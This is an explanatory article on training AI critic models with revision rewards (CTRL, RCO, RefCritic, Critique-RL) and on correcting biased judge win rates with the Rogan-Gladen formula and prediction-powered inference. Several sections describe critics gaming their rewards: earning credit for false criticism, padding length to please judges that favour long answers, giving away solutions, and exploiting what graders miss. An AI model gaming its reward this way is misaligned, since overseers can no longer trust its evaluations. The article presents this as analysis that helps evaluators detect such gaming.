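Four methods from 2025 use versions of this reward. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues) introduced CTRL, and *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues) introduced RCO. *RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues) and *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues) introduced the methods of the same names.

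| Method | Reward for a critique | Training tasks | Example of accuracy before and after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL | 1 if the revised program passes all its tests, otherwise 0 | Programming | 7.9% to 11.8% on contest problems |
| RCO | The share of revisions that a judge model prefers to the original, with ties as half | Dialogue, summaries, questions, mathematics and programming | 42.1% to 71.0% on school mathematics |
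| RefCritic | 1 for a correct verdict on the answer, plus the share of revisions that are correct if the critic rightly rejected it | Mathematics | 14.4% to 21.2% on AIME 2025, a hard mathematics contest |
| Critique-RL | First, 1 for a correct verdict; later, 1 for a correct revision plus a smaller reward for the verdict | Mathematics | 45.7% to 58.4% on competition mathematics |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the tests and models differ. The models are also small and old by current standards. Some of the gains would have happened without the training. In the RCO study, the same school mathematics answers improved from 42.1% to 58.1% with an untrained critic.

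CTRL trains a critic with a yes-or-no reward. For each faulty program, the critic writes a group of critiques, the writer revises the program once for each, and a critique earns the reward if its revision passes the tests. Training favours critiques that did better than their group's average. If two of eight critiques lead to a working program, the average reward is 0.25, so those two become more likely and the other six less likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the critic learns nothing from the group. After five rounds of criticism and revision, accuracy reached 16.2%. The critic also helped a stronger writer, GPT-4o, improve from 20.6% to 25.5% over five rounds.

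Yu and colleagues compared RCO with training critics on preferences, where a model judge chose the better of two critiques. With the same starting model, the preference-trained critic reached 60.8% on school mathematics, compared with 71.0% for RCO. On harder mathematics problems, the preference-trained critic reached 21.9%, below both the untrained critic (25.4%) and RCO (32.3%). The preference-trained critics often wrote thorough analyses but vague suggestions, and sometimes made false claims.

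For 200 answers, people also compared the two critics' critiques and, separately, the revisions that followed. RCO's critiques had a win rate of 54%, which could be chance, but its revisions had a win rate of 60%. Asking people only which critique they preferred could therefore have missed a difference in how useful the critiques were.

A critic can also judge correctly whether an answer is right but do little to help improve it. Before the reinforcement learning stage, Tang and colleagues trained a critic to imitate selected critiques. The accuracy of its verdicts rose from 51.8% to 80.6%, but the accuracy of answers after revision rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%. Its critiques often said where an error was without explaining how to fix it.

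However, the revision reward accounts for only part of RefCritic's later gain. Rewarding correct verdicts alone raised accuracy to 18.5%. Further training with the same reward raised it to 19.6%, while adding the revision reward instead raised it to 21.2%. That 1.6-point difference is less than half a problem on a 30-problem contest, though the revision reward had a similar advantage on a larger set of olympiad problems (55.7% against 53.6%).

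RefCritic's critiques also grew from about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) to 3,500. The training did not reward length itself, so the increase here was probably a by-product of more careful checking.

### Critics that are too bold or too timid

Xi and colleagues found that revision rewards alone can produce poor critics, and that the kind of failure depends on the reward. They tried three versions:

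| Answer before and after revision | Correct revision | Change in correctness | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, then right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Right, then wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong, then wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The "correction" reward made critics aggressive. They got the writer to fix more wrong answers, but also kept pushing it to change right answers into wrong ones. The other two rewards made critics too conservative, so the writer kept its right answers but corrected too few wrong ones.

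For example, suppose that advice to change a wrong answer fixes it 20% of the time, and advice to change a right answer spoils it 50% of the time. Let w be the chance that the answer is wrong. Under the first two rewards, the critic gains by advising a change only when 0.2w > 0.5(1 − w), that is, when w is above 71%. Under the correction reward, the critic loses only 0.2 points for spoiling a right answer, so it gains by advising a change whenever w is above 33%. When w is between 33% and 71%, advising a change raises the critic's expected reward but lowers the expected number of right answers.

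The first two rewards therefore encourage sensible caution in a critic that cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. To fix more wrong answers without spoiling right ones, the critic has to get better at telling them apart. But in Xi and colleagues' experiments, each of the three rewards improved the critic's verdicts on either right or wrong answers and worsened its verdicts on the other kind.

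Critique-RL trains a critic in two stages. The first stage rewards the critic only for correctly judging whether the original answer is right. The second rewards it when the revised answer is correct, but also gives a smaller reward for judging the original answer correctly and penalizes the critic for drifting too far from its first-stage version.

With the larger of the two main models, 85.2% of verdicts on competition mathematics were correct, compared with 71.4% for a critic trained with CTRL's method. Accuracy after revision was 58.4%, compared with 53.9% for the CTRL critic. With the smaller model, accuracy after revision fell from 48.6% to 47.6% without the first stage and to 45.9% without the second. After the first stage, using the correction reward in the second lowered accuracy by only about one point.

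CTRL's results show that a plain revision reward can work. Its critic caused the writer to spoil 0.85% of all contest programs in one round, compared with 1.82% for the untrained critic. Xie and colleagues had first trained the critic on critiques written with the help of test results. This greatly improved its verdicts and may have partly served the same purpose as Critique-RL's first stage.

*ReCrit* (2026) applies a similar idea to scientific questions. It trains a model to respond well to criticism, using a reward that depends on which of the four changes in the table occurred. A judge must still decide whether each answer is correct.

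### Credit for the wrong reason

A revision can succeed even if the criticism was false. In the earlier example, `return [[]] * n` returns a list containing the same inner list n times. Suppose a critic writes: "This crashes when n is 0. Build each list separately." The first sentence is false, but a writer who follows the second will fix the real bug. CTRL would give this critic a reward of 1, the same as a critic that explained the bug correctly.

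A critic could also earn the reward by writing out the whole corrected program, which helps the writer but may teach a human reader little about what was wrong. Tang and colleagues filtered the data for RefCritic's first training stage to remove critiques that risked giving away the solution.

A critic rewarded only for successful revisions gets no credit for a correct criticism that the writer cannot act on. If it finds a gap in a proof and nobody knows how to close it, the revised proof will still be wrong. The critic would earn credit for its correct verdict under RefCritic, but its reward under CTRL would be zero. Training only on the success of revisions may therefore lead a critic to neglect the faults that are hardest to repair, including fatal ones.

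The writer might also have succeeded on a second attempt without a critique. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) tests for this in simulated shopping and science tasks. After a first attempt, the writer either revised its work using a critique or tried again without one, with the same computing budget. Critiques consistently produced larger gains, and the difference was greatest late in training. Developers who report only the accuracy before and after revision omit this comparison.

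### Tasks without a checker

Tests can check a revised program, and an answer key can check a revised mathematics solution, but there is no such check for a revised essay or philosophical argument. For these tasks, RCO asks a model whether it prefers the revision to the original, so the grader's biases can return when the model compares the two versions. If the model favors long answers, the critic can get a higher reward by telling the writer to add detail.

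The human comparisons in Yu and colleagues' study are tentative evidence of this limit. In programming, people preferred the revisions that followed RCO's critiques in 67.5% of cases and those that followed the preference-trained critic's in 15%. In dialogue, they preferred RCO's revisions in 35% of cases and the other critic's in 42.5%. With only 40 cases per task, the dialogue result could be chance, but RCO's advantage was clearest on work that a computer could also have checked. Most of the alternative judges that Yu and colleagues tried made little difference to the results. This shows that the method does not depend on one judge, but the judges could still share a bias.

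Xi and colleagues also tried Critique-RL on news summaries, with a reward model's score in place of an answer key. The average score was 19.7 without a critic, 19.9 with an untrained critic and 20.8 with the trained one. But they used the same reward model to train the critic and to score the results, so the gain shows that the critic learned to raise that score. People would have to compare the summaries to find out whether they were better.

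*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) proposes a stricter reward for creative writing and research reports. A critique's credit depends on whether it identifies a valid problem, whether the writer acts on it and whether that aspect of the work improves. The critic that wrongly reported a crash would not get full credit under this reward, even though its advice fixed the bug. The writer also trains on the revisions, so the critic has to adapt as the writer gets better.

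A small critic trained this way did better than a much larger untrained one. It also beat critics trained only on the quality of the critique or only on the quality of the revision, which suggests that each reward corrects some of the other's errors. But without an answer key, a grader still has to decide whether a problem is valid and whether the work improved. To test whether the critic is exploiting that grader, a developer could have experts check a random sample of critiques from before and after training. If the rewards and the share of false claims both rise, the critic has probably learned to exploit what the grader misses.

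## A worked evaluation that combines the checks

Suppose a company must choose between two AI critics that review changes to its software. Programmers compared the critics' reviews of 1,000 changes and preferred critic A's in 60% of cases. The company wants to know whether A is also more accurate. A's reviews tend to be longer, so the programmers may have preferred them for their length.

To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that one review in each pair is more accurate and that experts can tell which by checking every item.

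### Correcting the win rate

Let s be the chance that graders pick A when A is more accurate, and f the chance that they pick A when B is. If A is more accurate in a share x of the pairs, then

win rate = x × s + (1 − x) × f

and solving for x gives

x = (win rate − f) / (s − f)

The same win rate of 60% can therefore come from very different critics:

| | Graders who ignore length | Graders who favour length |
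|---|---|---|
| s | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| f | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Share of pairs in which A is more accurate | 0.35/0.50 = 70% | 0.15/0.30 = 50% |
| A's wins when A is more accurate | 525 | 375 |
| A's wins when B is more accurate | 75 | 225 |

If f is 0.45, the win rate shows no advantage in accuracy. These graders are right 75% of the time when A is more accurate, but only 55% of the time when B is.

Collecting more preference comparisons would not show which column is true, because *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that comparisons alone cannot separate quality from a grader's taste in presentation. A team also needs other information, such as a few trusted verdicts or pairs of rewritten texts. In tests of fifteen AI judges, the cheap ones strongly favoured wordy answers and the leading ones did not, so a team has to estimate s and f for its own graders.

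The formula comes from medicine. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, pointed out that the share of people who test positive is a poor estimate of the share who have the disease, because tests miss some cases and raise false alarms. Here, "A is more accurate" corresponds to having the disease, and "graders prefer A" to testing positive.

### How much checking the correction needs

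To estimate s and f, experts establish which review is more accurate in some of the pairs, and the team counts how often graders picked A in each kind. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the method to AI judges and give the standard error of the result. With w for the win rate, n for the number of comparisons, and m_A and m_B for the numbers of checked pairs in which A and B were more accurate, it is

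√[ w(1 − w)/n + x² × s(1 − s)/m_A + (1 − x)² × f(1 − f)/m_B ] / (s − f)

For the graders who favour length, with 100 checked pairs of each kind, this is

√(0.00024 + 0.00047 + 0.00062) / 0.30 = 0.12

Dividing by 0.30 more than triples the uncertainty. For the graders who ignore length, the square root happens to be the same, but the divisor is 0.50, so the standard error is 0.07.

More checking helps, but slowly:

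| Checked pairs of each kind | Standard error | 95% interval around 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.23 | 6% to 94% |
| 100 | 0.12 | 26% to 74% |
| 400 | 0.075 | 35% to 65% |
| Unlimited | 0.05 | 40% to 60% |

The last row is a floor, because the 1,000 preference comparisons have a sampling error of their own, and the correction magnifies that too.

The corrected result can be useless when s or f is estimated from few cases. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, correct a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The corrected figure is 2.4%, but its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, largely because the false alarm rate was estimated from only 32 people without HIV. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one error rate was estimated from three labelled cases, and three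 of the four corrected percentages were below zero. The formula gives an impossible answer whenever the win rate falls outside the range from f to s.

### Prediction-powered inference

If the experts checked a random sample of the company's own pairs, the team can get a much better estimate by counting how often A was more accurate in that sample. With 200 random pairs and a true share of 50%, the standard error of the share is √(0.25/200), or 0.035. The correction has a standard error of 0.12 with 200 checked pairs, which the direct count would match with 17 random pairs. The correction does so badly because it uses the checked pairs only for information about the graders and ignores how often A was more accurate in them.

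Prediction-powered inference starts from the count and uses the cheap grades to sharpen it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have a few careful measurements and a great many machine predictions, building on older methods from survey sampling. A later version adds a weight, λ:

estimate = experts' share for A in the checked pairs + λ × (A's win rate in the unchecked pairs − A's win rate in the checked pairs)

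The part in brackets corrects for an unlucky sample. If graders liked A more in the checked pairs than in the others, the sample probably contains too many pairs in which A did well, so the estimate moves down. If λ is 0, the formula doesn't use the graders' preferences. If λ is 1, it is the original method, which takes A's win rate among graders in the unchecked pairs and subtracts the graders' average error in the checked ones.

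Suppose experts check 200 random pairs and find A more accurate in 102 of them (51%). Graders preferred A in 62% of those pairs and in 59.5% of the other 800. The best λ for graders with s = 0.75 and f = 0.45 is about 0.25, so the estimate is

0.51 + 0.25 × (0.595 − 0.62) = 0.504

The 95% interval is about 44% to 57%, which excludes the 70% the company would have reported if it had assumed its graders ignored length.

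| Method, with 200 checked pairs | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Rogan and Gladen's correction | 0.12 |
| Prediction-powered inference with λ = 1 | 0.045 |
| Counting the experts' verdicts | 0.035 |
| Prediction-powered inference with λ = 0.25 | 0.034 |

The 800 unchecked comparisons add almost nothing here, and with λ = 1 they make the estimate worse. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a rule of thumb for the benefit. When cheap grades are plentiful, they reduce the number of expert checks needed by roughly the square of their correlation with the truth. For yes-or-no verdicts, that square is

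x(1 − x)(s − f)² / (w(1 − w))

This is 0.09 for the graders who favour length, a saving of about 9%. For graders with s = 0.9 and f = 0.1, and x at 50%, the saving would be 64%.

Very small samples carry a further risk, because the team also has to estimate λ from the checked pairs. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that for data that follow a bell curve, the method beats a plain count only if the correlation is above 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of checked cases. The correlation here is about 0.31, so as a rough guide the team would need at least 13 checked pairs. The paper also reports that using the same cases to choose λ and compute the estimate tends to make the interval too narrow. The team can avoid this by splitting the checked pairs in half, choosing λ on one half and computing the estimate on the other, then swapping the halves.

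Results on real data match the ranking in the table. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) had AI judges compare chatbots' answers and corrected the win rates with human votes on about 10% of the pairs. The 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide on average with a tuned λ, and 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan and Gladen's formula, nearly the whole range from 0 to 1. Without correction, the interval never contained the true win rate in three of the six combinations of judge and chatbots. The true win rate here was based on human preference, so a company using the same correction would learn which critic people like but not which is more accurate.

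### When the checked pairs come from elsewhere

Rogan and Gladen's correction is useful when the checked pairs are not a random sample. A team might already have pairs built from planted errors, so it knows which review is more accurate without paying an expert. Suppose it built 100 pairs in which A is more accurate and 100 in which B is, its graders ignore length, and A is more accurate in 70% of ordinary pairs. Counting the checked pairs would give 50%, because the team chose that mix. Prediction-powered inference with λ = 1 would give 60%, and the correction would give the right answer, 70%. Lee and colleagues recommend the correction for this reason.

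Even so, they found that none of seven AI judges was accurate enough on chatbot comparisons for the correction to work better than using the same number of human labels directly. For the correction to help, a grader that recognizes both kinds of pair equally well has to be right at least 85% of the time, even in the most favourable case. One AI judge did reach the required accuracy on AlpacaEval.

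The correction also assumes that s and f are the same in the checked pairs as in the new ones. If the company took s = 0.75 and f = 0.25 from an earlier comparison of equally long reviews, it would report that A was more accurate in 70% of pairs when the true figure was 50%.

In a real example from Fiedler's *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), an AI judge marked two small models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw marks put it 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used one set of error rates for both models put it 33 points behind. The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers (s − f was 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's). Prediction-powered inference with separate checks for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but overstated the gap at 14.9 points. With s − f as low as 0.09,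 no method gave a trustworthy figure, and Fiedler advises weakening the claim in such cases rather than looking for a more flattering formula.

### The order of work

A company that plans the evaluation from the start can avoid most of these problems:

1. Fix the criteria. The team writes down how many points a serious find, a nitpick and a false claim are worth, and how close two scores must be to count as equal. Prediction-powered inference can handle the half points for such ties, but the simple correction above cannot.
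2. Sample the works. The team picks code changes at random from those the critics will face in use, and runs both critics on every one. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, found on six sets of machine translations that comparing systems on the same inputs was generally more efficient than giving each system different ones.
3. Plant errors in some additional works and leave others clean. The team keeps these works out of the random sample, since they would change how often each critic does well.
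4. Blind the sources. Somebody removes the critics' names and puts all reviews into one layout. This may not be enough, because Cooper and colleagues hid the source of each critique from their raters and report that it was often obvious when a model had written it. Asking raters to guess the source shows how well the blinding worked.
5. Run the rewrite tests for length, confidence and nitpicking on the graders.
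6. Check a random sample of items. Experts judge every item in both reviews of, say, 200 random pairs, without knowing which review the graders preferred. A second expert repeats some of the pairs to measure agreement.
7. Follow outcomes, such as whether programmers fix the reported fault when they can't see the comment.

Experts make mistakes too. If they pick the wrong review in 10% of pairs at random, a true share of 70% will look like 66%. A bias that experts share with the graders would be worse, because the correction assumes the experts are right. Having experts mark each claim as right or wrong reduces that risk, since it makes them less likely to reward a review for looking thorough.

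Suppose the company gets these results. Experts judged A more accurate in about 50% of pairs. A found 66 of 100 planted errors and B found 63, a difference that could easily be chance. On 100 clean works, A made 140 false claims and B made 70. When the team padded B's reviews to the length of A's, A's win rate fell from 60% to 51%. A's reviews are longer and contain more false claims than B's, but find about as many faults, and graders preferred them mostly for their length. The company has no reason to choose A for its accuracy, and if false claims cause problems for its programmers, it should choose B.

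### What to cut on a small budget

The expert checks take the most time. If each review has five items and an item takes a little under ten minutes, as in Kim and colleagues' study, 200 pairs take about 320 hours. Critiques of short philosophical arguments are faster to check. At Cooper and colleagues' rate of 5 to 15 minutes per critique, 200 pairs take 33 to 100 hours.

A team that has not yet collected preferences should cut preference collection first. In the example, 800 extra comparisons lowered the standard error only from 0.035 to 0.034. Outcome tracking is slow and hard to interpret, so it can go next unless the company already keeps the records. The rewrite tests can go third. They show why graders prefer a critic, which matters a great deal if the grades will train a model, but the team can find out which critic is more accurate without them. Planted errors can go fourth, because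 a fault that both critics miss does not affect which is better, but without planted errors the team can say little about recall.

A team that has to scale back should reduce the random check last. Checking 50 pairs takes about 80 hours and gives a standard error of 0.07, which is small enough to tell a share of 50% from one of 70%. Smaller differences require more pairs. To have an 80% chance of detecting that A is more accurate in 60% of pairs, a team needs to check about 200, and for 55% it needs nearly 800. Written criteria and hidden sources add almost no work, so a team has no reason to drop them.

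### What a report should state

Fiedler's checklist for reports on AI judges includes the correction used, the source of the checked cases, the grader's error rates and an interval for every estimate. The table adapts this checklist to AI critics and adds the other checks.

| What to state | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Win rate, number of comparisons and treatment of ties | The report gives no other evidence of accuracy |
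| Share of pairs in which experts found A more accurate, with its interval | The interval includes 50% |
| s, f and the number of checked pairs of each kind | s − f is close to zero, or the win rate lies outside the range from f to s |
| How the team chose the checked pairs | They come from other critics, or only from planted errors |
| Length and number of items per critique | One critic's critiques are nearly always longer |
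| Planted errors found, and false claims per clean work | The critic that finds more errors also makes many more false claims |
| Agreement between experts on the same items | Experts rarely agree on which items are wrong |
| Share of comments that developers acted on, by severity | Most of the changes are trivial |
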